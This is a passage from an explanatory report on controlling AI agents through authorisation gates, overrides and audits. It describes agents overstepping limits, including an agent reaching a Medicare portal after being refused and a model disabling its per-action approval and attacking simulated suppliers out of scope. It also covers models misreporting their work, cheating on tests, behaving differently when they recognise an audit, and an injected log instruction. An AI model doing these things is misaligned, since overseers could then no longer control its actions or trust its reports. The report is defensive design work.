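$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

which they interpret as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. With scores of 0.8 and 0.1, $v$ is 0.82. But 20 policies that each return a mere 0.05 give a $v$ of 0.64, so the system may block an action to which no single policy objects. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this. The formula also assumes that violations of different policies are independent, which is doubtful when several policies react to the same payroll file.

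The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. The paper describes an existing engine from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. The engine's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against real violations.

Shi and colleagues argue that even a check that considers the context can't determine whether a harmless step, such as listing the files in a folder, is preparation for deleting them. It would have to predict everything the agent will do next, which no general method can do. A policy on paths avoids this problem because it looks back at the steps already taken and can be applied when the agent proposes the deletion. But it needs a record of every step. If the agent writes a script that makes ten payments and runs it as a single action, the decision point may record one step and miss the payments inside it.

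### Accounts and services acquired during a task

An agent can also finish a task with more power than it started with, without exceeding any of its permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is authorised to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. It orders the right product, pays the right price and gets a valid receipt, but the provider also delivers an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. Every check on the purchase passes because none covers what the purchased resource can do.

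A spending limit is a poor substitute for such a check. An agent could spend nothing and still sign up for four free helpers under four names when its company allows only one. It could also get a refund for a service and keep using it because the credential still works.

Zhu and Wang's design separates acquiring a resource from being able to use it. The agent proposes the purchase, the system reserves the money and sends the order, and whatever comes back goes into quarantine. A component called a resolver then uses the provider's own records to work out what the resource can actually do. The system activates the resource only after comparing these capabilities with the agent's limits. The agent never holds the raw credential, only a handle that works through a broker, which checks each later use. If the provider's evidence is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine.

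The comparison has to cover combinations of permissions as well as single ones. A company might let an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. If an agent that can read supplier records then acquires a publishing account, it breaks this rule even though each permission is allowed on its own. The intersection $C \cap S$ can't express this, so the ceiling has to include rules about which permissions may be held together.

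In the tests, a reference version of the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, which started real software containers, both harmless cases ran to completion and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start request. Zhu and Wang, who both work at the company Accentrust, prepared these small sets of cases themselves. Their safety proofs also assume that every acquisition goes through the broker. If the invoice agent opens a free account through an ordinary web browser, nothing quarantines that account.

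### Why a refusal should end the attempt

At 10:05 the decision point refuses the 180-dollar payment to the coffee-machine firm because the agent's payments audit has lapsed. The agent may still be technically able to log in to the bank's website with a password saved in the browser, or ask a colleague's agent to pay. Both would exceed its authority, because the company has decided that the agent may not make payments for now. The payment tool is only where the company enforces that decision.

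It would be a mistake for the agent to treat an open route around the gate as permission, since it is usually open because nobody thought of it. The agent also may not know why it was refused. A reviewer may suspect that somebody has tampered with the agent, in which case the agent's own judgement that the payment is harmless is worth little. And if the agent pays the bill another way, the bill disappears from the queue and nobody learns that the audit has lapsed.

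The agent should instead report which payment the gate blocked, the reason it received, and what remains undone. It can then continue with work it is still allowed to do, such as reading the other invoices. Kaptein and colleagues' design is similar but stricter, because a block fails the whole task and the system escalates the incident to people. Someone with the authority can then grant an exception, and the payment goes through the gate in the normal way.

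An agent can still reasonably try again after a technical fault, such as a slow response from the payment system. It can tell a fault from a refusal more easily if the enforcement point returns a different message for each. It can also use a second route, as long as that route wouldn't produce the effect that the gate refused. For example, it can look up a supplier's address in a public register if the supplier's website is down, but it shouldn't pay through the bank's website after the payment tool has refused the payment.

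A company can't rely on the agent to follow this rule, so it should also close the other routes it knows of. The audit can test whether the agent follows the rule. For example, an auditor could let a test agent's approval lapse, leave a working password for a dummy bank account within the agent's reach, and see whether it reports the block or uses the password.

### Agents that went past their limits in 2026

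In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data. "There were blocks which were clearly coming back [and] telling the AI agent, 'no'," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

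The agent had a legitimate task, and it broke in without anyone tricking it. It had been refused access while another route was technically open. Its operators learned of the breach only in August, through a review that OpenAI began after its agents' attack on the platform Hugging Face, and they didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. If the agent had stopped and reported the first block, its operators could have known in June that it needed data it had no right to.

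In September, UK AISI also reported evidence from controlled tests, in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which went through fewer tests. In some runs the model went ahead despite instructions that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Under a ceiling, the lack of an explicit ban is no justification, because the agent may do only what the ceiling includes.

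UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. In another simulation, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra drew 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So it isn't clear that Astra oversteps more often in general. But the flagged cases are relevant to a gate. In one, Astra turned off the requirement for approval of each action and then scheduled an automated job.

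OpenAI decided in September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing hard tasks instead of stopping short, but that OpenAI has trouble training a model to push through obstacles while staying inside its permitted scope. An agent trained to push through obstacles may treat a compliance gate as one of them.

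GPT-6.1 Astra also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which is a problem for any company that relies on its agent to report a block. The enforcement point should therefore notify a person directly of each block, and a reviewer should compare the agent's report with the logs of the payment system and the bank.

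## Who may override a gate?

An override is an authorised decision to set aside a gate's result. When the enforcement point blocks the 180-dollar payment to the coffee-machine firm, the head of payments may know that the audit lapsed only because the auditor is ill, and want to allow the payment. If a supplier phones about a strange transfer, she may also want to stop an agent whose status is still good.

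A company has four separate powers to hand out:

- tightening an agent's access in an emergency
- restoring access after a stop
- granting a temporary exception to an agent that fails the gate
- changing the gate's rule

Mistakes with these powers do different amounts of damage. A needless stop delays some bills, and a bad exception lets through only the payments it covers. A bad rule change affects every agent under the rule, and it's harder to notice because requests that should fail now pass.

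The earlier formula for effective authority needs two more sets to include overrides. Let $X$ be the actions under a current exception and $B$ the actions that somebody has blocked. Then

$$E = \bigl(C \cap (S \cup X)\bigr) \setminus B$$

When the payments audit lapses, an exception for "pay" puts "pay" back into $E$. An exception for "export" would have no effect, because "export" is outside the ceiling $C$. If someone blocks payments, the agent can't pay even with an exception.

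### Why a clerk may stop the agent but not release it

Suppose a clerk suspects that the invoice agent is paying forged bills. Let $p$ be the probability that she is right, $H$ the loss if a faulty agent carries on, and $D$ the cost of stopping a healthy one. Stopping it is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{D}{H+D}$$

If an hour of bad payments costs $5,500 and a needless stop costs $300 in clerks' time and late fees, stopping the agent is worthwhile once the chance that something is wrong exceeds about 5%. A clerk can therefore stop it on a hunch, but whoever releases it has to be about 95% sure that nothing is wrong. That takes someone who can read the logs and judge whether a repair worked.

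The argument assumes that stopping an agent does little harm. If an agent orders blood for a hospital, stopping it needlessly might do as much harm as letting it run for an hour while something is wrong. The threshold for stopping it would then be 50%, and a hunch would no longer be enough.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the clerk halts the invoice agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may pay the same bill again when it restarts. mosiddi describes a partial remedy in Microsoft's toolkit, which reverses the earlier steps of a job when a later one fails. It could delete a draft but couldn't recall money from a supplier's bank. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that when agent identities are disabled, some Microsoft products may fall back to ordinary software accounts, which lack the tracking Entra provides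 for agents. Too broad a stop could therefore move work to accounts the company watches less closely.

People will sometimes stop the agent by mistake or out of malice. If 20 clerks each stop it needlessly once a month, the company loses $6,000 a month, more than a bad hour would have cost. It makes sense to let only a few people on each shift stop the agent, log each stop under the person's name, and have someone available who can quickly reverse a mistake.

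A person with little technical authority also needs a stop that is hard to get wrong. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents that manage cloud software, Podala Narasimha (2026) calls for a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's account, ends its sessions, cuts its network connections and shuts it down. Software can also stop agents. According to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks high-risk agents, and companies should check that it is switched on.

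### Sponsors, owners and administrators

In Entra, an agent's sponsor is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. The owner manages the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor can disable the agent, but only an owner or an administrator can enable it again.

Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could also enable agents. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a September entry in the EntraDiff change log, shows that Microsoft removed that statement and added that sponsors who disable an agent by mistake need help to recover it. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) records the same correction for the portal where sponsors manage their agents. The entries show a change to the documentation's wording, so the product may have worked this way all along.

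| Power | Who holds it in Entra |
|---|---|
| Disable one agent | Its sponsor, its owner or an Agent ID Administrator |
| Block all agents | A Conditional Access Administrator |
| Enable a disabled agent | Its owner or an administrator |
| Clear a high risk level | A Security Administrator |
| Change the access policies | A Conditional Access Administrator |

*Least privileged roles by task* (2026) lists Security Administrator as the lowest role that can dismiss all risk events. AdminDroid's vendor guide, *Block high risk agents using identity protection*, names either that role or Global Administrator for clearing an agent's risk. For people's accounts, Microsoft's *What is Identity Protection?* lists a lesser role, Security Operator, that can clear a risk but can't change policies. This separation is useful for agents too, because an analyst who clears a false alarm doesn't need to edit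 the rule that raised it.

An administrator can clear an agent's risk in two ways. Microsoft explains that "confirm safe" sets the risk level to none and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "dismiss risk" lets the system flag such activity again. If the invoice agent set off an alarm by working through a quarter-end backlog at night, dismissing the risk is safer, because the next burst of night-time payments may come from a thief.

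Entra's division of powers has a weakness in the owner's role. Owners are often the developers who built the agent, and one owner can enable it without anyone else's agreement. The sponsor might stop the invoice agent at 10:05, and a developer who is confident in a quick fix might restart it at 10:20 with all its old permissions.

The Agentic Trust Framework, by contrast, requires at least two sign-offs for every promotion. A company could require the same sign-offs before an agent returns to a level after a stop. In Entra, the company would have to enforce this through its own procedures, because the owner's button works without the sign-offs.

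Microsoft provides three policies for holding all agents, which block agents' own identities, their user accounts, and people signing in to agents. It advises running them in report-only mode first. There is no time for that during an attack, so a company should create and test the policies beforehand and leave them ready to enforce. The person who enforces them needs the Conditional Access Administrator role, which also allows them to delete the approval rule. Most emergency staff would be better off with a narrower role, such as Entra SOC Identity Responder, which Microsoft's task list now includes for containing compromised accounts during an incident.

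Accounts that hold override powers also attract attackers. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let anyone with the Agent ID Administrator role take over software accounts unrelated to agents. An attacker with that role could become an account's owner, add a credential and sign in with it. At the company with the invoice agent, someone with a role meant for managing agents could have taken over the payment system's own account.

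### Keeping agents away from the controls

If the invoice agent could grant its own exceptions, it could bypass the gate whenever it chose. Giving that power to a subagent it directs is no better, because the subagent relies on the invoice agent's instructions and account of events, so its approval adds little. A forged invoice that fools one may also fool the other, particularly if they run on the same model. An independent monitoring agent can reasonably have the power to impose a block, but a person should decide whether to lift it.

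Entra enforces some of this by blocking agents from many highly privileged roles, even if an administrator consents. But Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) found that an agent could still become a Windows 365 Administrator, a role that can manage security groups. If membership of such a group gives access to the payment system, an agent with this role might be able to add itself to the group. In its tests, Compass Security also found no restriction on giving agents roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including Owner, which can assign access to others.

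Microsoft notes that software accounts can own agents, so that a managing service can change or delete the agents without a person's involvement. The company using the invoice agent should check that the agent can't sign in as that service or give it instructions. Podala Narasimha gives a similar rule for cloud permissions. A platform team controls the link between an agent and its cloud account, so an agent that can edit its own workspace can't widen its cloud access.

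According to mosiddi, Microsoft's toolkit instead lets agents modify the policies by default if they score at least 900, which puts them in the top ring. But a record of paying bills correctly is poor evidence that an agent should write the rules for payments. Under the weights and penalties in Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent could also break policy five times and still score 912.5 if it had full marks on everything else.

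The larger problem is that the agent can keep this power after its score drops. Suppose it reaches 900 and lowers the threshold for the top ring to 500. Its score can then fall by hundreds of points before it loses the ring. Even after it loses the ring, its other edits stay in force until somebody finds them. Companies can change the rings, and the simplest fix is to follow the toolkit's formal specification, which reserves the top ring for the system itself.

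An agent can still help people who hold these powers. Microsoft offers one that looks for gaps in a company's access policies. It can create new policies only in report-only mode, and it needs approval to change existing ones. Similarly, when a standard user asks Microsoft's SRE Agent to repair a fault in cloud software, the agent sends its plan to an administrator for approval before carrying it out, according to Microsoft.

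### An exception for twelve bills

Say the invoice agent's payments audit expires on 30 September, the auditor is ill until 6 October, and twelve small bills fall due in between. A sound exception might look like this:

- Approver: the head of payments, by name
- Reason: audit delayed by illness, twelve bills due
- Scope: the twelve listed invoices, each under 500 dollars
- Expiry: 6 October at 17:00
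- Log: the exception's number on every payment made under it
- Review: the auditor checks all twelve payments on 7 October

Someone other than the agent's developer should approve an override, because the developer has a stake in the agent looking reliable. The override should cover only what was approved. If it lets an agent process twelve bills until 17:00, a thirteenth should stay blocked, however harmless it seems. The override should also expire automatically, because nobody will be waiting to remove it.

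Entra's ordinary tools only partly support this. Microsoft points out that permissions granted directly to an agent have no built-in expiry, approver or review schedule. Access packages instead bundle permissions for a limited period. A sponsor can request one with a business justification and decide whether to extend it when it expires. But a package only grants permissions, so a policy that requires the Finance_Approved label would still block the agent. An administrator could set the label back to Finance_Approved, but the register would then show an approval that never took place. A separate label, such as Exception_Until_6_October, would keep the register accurate, but the policy would have to accept that label and a scheduled script would have to remove it.

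For a single large or unusual payment, Podala Narasimha proposes a stricter form of approval. The system suspends the agent's call and asks a person to approve it. That person sees who requested the call and why, the exact values the agent would submit, and a preview of the effect. The approval expires, and it contains a hash of the tool and those values. If a clerk approves a payment of 2,000 dollars to one account and the agent then submits 2,000 dollars to another, the hashes differ and the approval is invalid.

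The hash doesn't stop the agent from submitting the same payment twice before the approval expires, so the system should also cancel each payment approval after one use. The agent has to submit actual values, too. If it asks to "pay the outstanding balance", the balance can grow after the clerk approves the request, and the hash will stay the same.

In this design, an approved call must still pass the other controls. A separate check at the cloud platform examines each approved call again and refuses some actions, such as deleting running production software, no matter who approved them. Similarly, a finance department could let a clerk waive a late audit but never the check on a supplier's bank details. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of the design.

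A company can also require more than one approver. mosiddi's sample rule for Microsoft's toolkit requires two approvals within 30 minutes before an agent may delete records. If the second approval doesn't arrive in time, the request should lapse, since treating silence as consent would reward an agent for asking when an approver is away.

### Messages that claim an override

Suppose the invoice agent opens an email saying that finance has approved an override and that it should pay at once. The agent doesn't need to work out whether this is true. If the override exists, it is in the approval register, and the decision point will find it when the agent submits the payment as usual. If the gate still refuses, the agent should treat the refusal like any other and forward the email to the people who handle overrides.

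This applies even when the email really comes from the head of payments. If she can release payments by writing to the agent, so can anyone who can imitate her. She should enter the exception in the register, where the company can check her identity and her authority to grant it.

Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker whose text is read by an agent may control everything the agent does next, so the controls have to work without the agent's cooperation. In one of his examples, an attacker writes a line in a software log telling any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout. Even if the agent tries to obey, the gateway in front of its tools blocks the request, the cloud platform would block it too, and the blocked request triggers an alarm.

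Instructions to stop deserve different treatment, because pausing does little harm. The agent can hold its payments while it asks the sponsor whether the instruction is genuine. It shouldn't hold them indefinitely, or anyone with an email account could shut down the company's payments.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long experience with exceptions to access rules, because a doctor who can't open a record in an emergency may harm the patient. Røstad and Edsberg examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital records system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff could open records outside their normal access if they gave a reason. In one month, more than two in five users did so, and they opened the records of over half the patients in the logs.

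Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff granted themselves access too often for it to count as exceptional. Staff often chose a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to search for misuse. Requiring a second person's approval should reduce the number of overrides, but it may not help much if that person approves everything. Warnings are also often overridden. A review of studies by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were right, since many alerts didn't matter for the patient concerned, but people who see mostly needless alerts get used to dismissing them.

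Reviewing exceptions afterwards is a safeguard only while there are few of them. If checking one properly takes ten minutes, ten exceptions a month take less than two hours, but three hundred take 50 hours, and the reviewer will start to skim.

Røstad and Edsberg could also use the hospital logs to see which needs the normal rules had failed to cover, where staff gave informative reasons. If the invoice agent gets an exception every September because the audit runs late, the company should move the audit to August. Whoever controls the rule should see a count of exceptions by reason, and should decide whether to change the rule when a reason keeps recurring.

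### A precedent from stock trading

US financial regulation already addresses who must control an automated gate. Brokers used to let some customers send orders to an exchange through the broker's connection without any checks. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to put automatic controls on this access to block orders that exceed a preset credit limit or appear to be mistakes.

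The rule places these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer can ask for a higher limit, but only the broker can raise it. The broker may use an outside company's software if that company is independent of the customer. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

The one narrow exception is that a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The two brokers need a written contract, and the first remains responsible.

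By the same logic, the supplier of the invoice agent shouldn't set the threshold at which the agent may pay, even if it also supplies the gate. The team whose work speeds up when the threshold falls shouldn't set it either. The precedent is weaker inside one company, because a broker and its customer are separate firms, and the broker stands to lose its own money when the customer's orders go wrong. The finance department owns the payment rule but also wants its bills paid, so somebody outside the department, such as the security team, would need to agree before it could loosen the rule.

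### Appealing against a lost status

Sometimes the party that loses access believes the gate's operator got the facts wrong. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, keeps a list of verified bots that site owners can choose to let in. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, from the list.

Cloudflare set out its evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. It created new websites that no search engine had indexed and forbade all bots from visiting them. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity's answers included details of their content. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity, when blocked, switched to a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, which made 3 to 6 million requests a day across the web.

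In *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. It said the requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower figure. Perplexity also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't a crawler, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply.

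These objections need different kinds of review. BrowserBase's records could help show whose traffic it was, and if Perplexity is right, Cloudflare overstated the scale, but that wouldn't explain what happened with the test websites. The argument about users does apply to those sites, since Cloudflare's staff had asked about them, but accepting it would change the rule for every similar assistant. A reviewer who can restore one company's status shouldn't be able to make that change alone.

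Cloudflare collected the evidence, made the decision and controlled the list, and it also sells tools for blocking bots. Its finding may still be right, but this is a good reason to want an outside reviewer. A company can arrange a similar review for its own gates. When the invoice agent loses its status, the sponsor should receive the evidence and be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, with an answer due within, say, a working day. Until then, the agent could still draft payments, but only a clerk could release them.

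## How can a gate be gamed?

If the invoice agent is likely to fail its audit, the people who run it may look for an easier audit instead of repairing it. The agent may do well on whatever the company measures without paying bills more safely. An outsider who wants access may build up a good record with little effort, or benefit from somebody else's. In all these cases the gate applies its rule correctly, but the company is wrong about what the agent's status shows.

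### Choosing a lenient auditor

The company that needs a certificate often picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails many clients risks losing them to a more lenient one. Suppose the invoice agent's developer can choose between two testers. One forges invoices that differ from real ones by a single digit in the account number, and the other forges invoices that misspell the supplier's name. The agent might pay all of the first tester's forgeries and none of the second's, and the second tester could then truthfully certify that the agent had passed a forgery test.

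In an invented example of the harm this does, 1,000 agents apply to a marketplace for access to payment tools, and 50 of them are unsafe. A strict auditor catches 80% of the unsafe agents, and a lenient one catches 20%. Each wrongly fails 19 of the 950 safe agents (2%).

| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agents that pass | 931 | 931 |
| Unsafe agents that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Share of passing agents that are unsafe | 1.1% | 4.1% |
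| Share of all applicants that pass | 94.1% | 97.1% |

With no audit, 5% of the agents would be unsafe, so the lenient audit reduces that share by less than a fifth. The pass rates are only three percentage points apart, and someone who looked only at them could mistake a lenient auditor for a good batch of agents.

Repeated attempts also weaken a strict audit. If an operator can try three strict auditors and show the marketplace only a pass, an unsafe agent passes with probability $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. Roughly 24 of the 50 unsafe agents then pass, along with nearly all the safe ones, and 2.5% of the passing agents are unsafe. This assumes the auditors make independent mistakes. If they all use the same test, trying again helps the operator less.

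The marketplace can appoint the auditors and require them to report failures as well as passes. The operator then can't choose its auditor, but it can still rehearse privately until the agent does well on that auditor's kind of test.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), from the professional body for American accountants, requires firms in its review programme to have peers examine their auditing practice every three years. If agents' audits had to be renewed every 90 days, a lenient auditor could issue about a dozen rounds of certificates between reviews.

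### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sells software that automates the work of proving compliance. Its customers use it to obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to be a former customer accused Delve of faking compliance and misleading hundreds of customers about it (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

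The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, summarised the accusations against Delve in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They include claims that compliance reports were fake and that "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certification firms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the claim that audit firms rubber-stamped the reports.

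Delve's founders deny this. In Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, they say an attacker bought the service under false pretences, took internal data and used it for a smear campaign. They call the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They also concede that Delve "grew too fast" and fell short of its own standard, and they have offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, has parted ways with it.

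According to Inc., Delve attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain why two companies have identically worded password policies, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results at companies with different systems. The auditors' working papers would be needed to settle the question, because they record what was tested and when, and neither the accusations nor the offer of new audits can replace that record.

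TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the certifications of Context AI, which trains AI agents and had recently disclosed a security incident. This doesn't show that a bad audit led to the incident, since well-audited companies have security incidents too.

If the allegations are true, a gate that required a SOC 2 report would have admitted Delve's customers even though nobody had really checked their compliance. IANS also warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face legal consequences. So a company that admits a supplier's agent based on such a report has reason to look for evidence that neither the supplier nor its auditor produced.

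The company could rerun part of the invoice agent's audit. If the certificate reports a perfect result but the agent mishandles one in ten test invoices, rerunning 20 of them would expose at least one mistake 88% of the time. This works for tests that the company can easily repeat. It wouldn't help much with a claim such as "staff respond to incidents within an hour", where the only evidence may be the supplier's own records.

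The accounting profession has been paying more attention to SOC 2 audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* attributes the concern to the growing volume of SOC 2 work. CertPro, a compliance vendor, reports that the AICPA wants auditors to adapt their tests to each organisation and planned to expand oversight of peer reviews involving SOC 2 from June 2026.

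### Narrow audits, forged certificates and different software

An honest auditor can still produce a misleading status if the operator decides what to audit. The developer of the invoice agent might ask for a test of reading and drafting, which the agent does well, and leave out payments. The certificate would be accurate, but if someone entered the agent in the approval register as "audited", the entry would not show that payments were left out.

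The decision point should therefore compare the scope of the audit with the requested action, so that an agent certified only for drafting can't use that certificate to make a payment. The comparison is only as precise as the auditor's description. "Handles supplier payments" might cover only domestic bills or foreign ones too, and a program that compares labels can't determine which the auditor meant.

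Some people forge a certificate instead of going through an audit. Hindustan Times' *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case* (2026) reports a false-claims settlement over an allegedly falsified data-centre certification. A company can catch forgeries by checking each certificate with the body that supposedly issued it. This check confirms that the certificate is genuine, but not that the issuer assessed the holder properly.

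An operator can also submit one version of the agent to the auditor and run another. The audited version might use an expensive model and refer every odd invoice to a clerk, while the one in daily use runs on a cheaper model and refers almost none. Attestation can expose the switch, unless the model runs on a supplier's servers where the company can't measure it.

### Agents that recognise a test

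An agent can pass an audit by behaving differently during it, even if the operator is honest and nobody has changed the software. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". For example, test invoices may have round amounts, invented supplier names and dates that all fall in one week, and a capable model may notice such details.

A model can behave more cautiously in an audit than in ordinary work without planning to deceive the auditor. If training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, that caution may not carry over. With or without a plan to deceive, the audit would be a poor guide to how the model behaves once the gate gives it access. The possibility also makes good results harder to interpret, as in UK AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra, where the model may have recognised the simulation.

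Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, though on purpose. The cars' software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Researchers measured emissions on the road and found they were higher than in the test.

A strict audit can become a lenient one if agents recognise when they are being audited. Suppose the 50 unsafe agents in the marketplace recognise the strict audit three times out of four and behave perfectly when they do. The audit still catches 80% of them when they don't recognise it, so its overall catch rate is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$. The share of unsafe agents among those that pass rises from 1.1% to 4.1% without any change in what the auditor does.

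An unannounced check is the equivalent of a road test for the invoice agent. The company can slip a forged invoice with a realistic supplier and amount into the ordinary mailbox, and stop any payment the agent submits for it. If the agent pays one forgery in ten, a single planted invoice would have a 10% chance of catching it, while planting one every working day would have about a 90% chance of catching it within 22 working days.

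During those 22 days the agent also pays real forgeries. The planted forgeries also have to be convincing, because an agent that can tell them from real invoices will pass these checks too. They test only the kinds of fraud that the finance staff thought of. If the staff always forge the bank details, they won't learn what the agent does with a genuine invoice that arrives twice.

The company can also compare the agent's conduct in announced tests with its logs from ordinary work. If the agent refers 30% of unusual invoices to a clerk during the audit but only 5% afterwards, the difference needs explaining. It may not be a sign of gaming, because the auditor probably chose harder invoices than the mailbox usually contains.

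### Pursuing the score

An agent may also improve its status by doing more of whatever the score counts. Under the 99% rule in Microsoft's toolkit, for example, an agent with two violations in 100 actions fails at 98%, but 200 more harmless reads would raise its score to 99.3%, which passes.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A colleague might edit the prompt so that the agent rereads every invoice before drafting a payment, to improve accuracy. The change adds many harmless actions, which raises the measured compliance of every agent with that prompt. An agent that has learned from experience what restores its access could develop the same habit on its own.

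Weighting actions by severity makes this padding much less effective. Suppose the 100 actions were 80 reads and 20 payments, both violations were payments, and each read counts a hundredth as much as a payment. The agent's actions then have a total weight of 20.8, and violations account for 2 of that, so the compliance rate is 90.4%. The 200 extra reads raise it only to 91.2%.

Somebody has to choose the weights before knowing which actions will turn out to be harmful. Reading a file may be given almost no weight, even though the file could contain every supplier's bank details. An agent can also pad its record by paying a bill in ten instalments, which adds ten good payments instead of one. These weaknesses are another reason to restrict the agent at its first serious violation, and a person should then decide when the restriction ends.

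An agent can also raise its accuracy score by handing off hard cases. Suppose the invoice agent is right on 99% of easy invoices and 80% of hard ones, and a fifth of the invoices are hard. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If it passes half the hard ones to a clerk, its accuracy on the rest rises to 96.9%. A finance department should want it to ask for help with hard invoices, so it would be a mistake to punish the agent for doing so. But its ability hasn't improved, and a promotion based on the higher figure might give it the hard invoices to handle alone. The company can avoid this by measuring accuracy on a random sample that includes hard invoices.

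An agent can also cheat to raise its score. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests.

A company that scores its agents should therefore keep the scoring program, the test answers and the logs where no agent can reach them. Unannounced checks are also harder to run when agents can communicate, because an invoice agent that recognises a planted invoice could describe it to the others. The company would then need to vary its forgeries more.

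The score should also use evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's records and the supplier's account statement. This evidence is harder to manipulate, but it arrives late. A supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment and may never report an overpayment.

### Good conduct followed by abuse

Someone can use an agent to build a genuine record of good behavior, then abuse the access it earns. Suppose the company raises an agent's payment limit from 500 to 5,000 dollars after 300 correct payments. Somebody who secretly controls the agent can let it work honestly for three months, then use the new limit to steal 5,000 dollars in one payment. The honest work takes the thief no extra effort, because it is the agent's job. After the theft, 300 of the agent's 301 payments are correct, or 99.7%.

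An agent may handle small invoices properly while it waits for one large opportunity to steal. Trust-Gated Capability Control was designed with such agents in mind, but its trust values fall only after an agent fails a check. Even unannounced checks may find nothing before the theft.

A company can limit what a good record allows an agent to do. It might hold an agent's first few payments above 500 dollars for a day while a clerk reviews them, and set a total daily limit that stays the same however high the agent's score is. If that limit is 1,000 dollars and the company needs two days to notice a theft, it loses at most 2,000 dollars. These restrictions also make an honest agent with an excellent record slower and less useful than it could be. The daily limit reduces the size of the first theft but doesn't prevent it, so it has to be low enough that the company can bear the loss.

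### Fresh identities and many identities

An operator can also abandon an agent's bad record by registering the same software under a new name, which computer scientists call whitewashing. Scoring rules sometimes make this attractive. Under Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent that returns from quarantine gets a score of 300, but a newly registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600.

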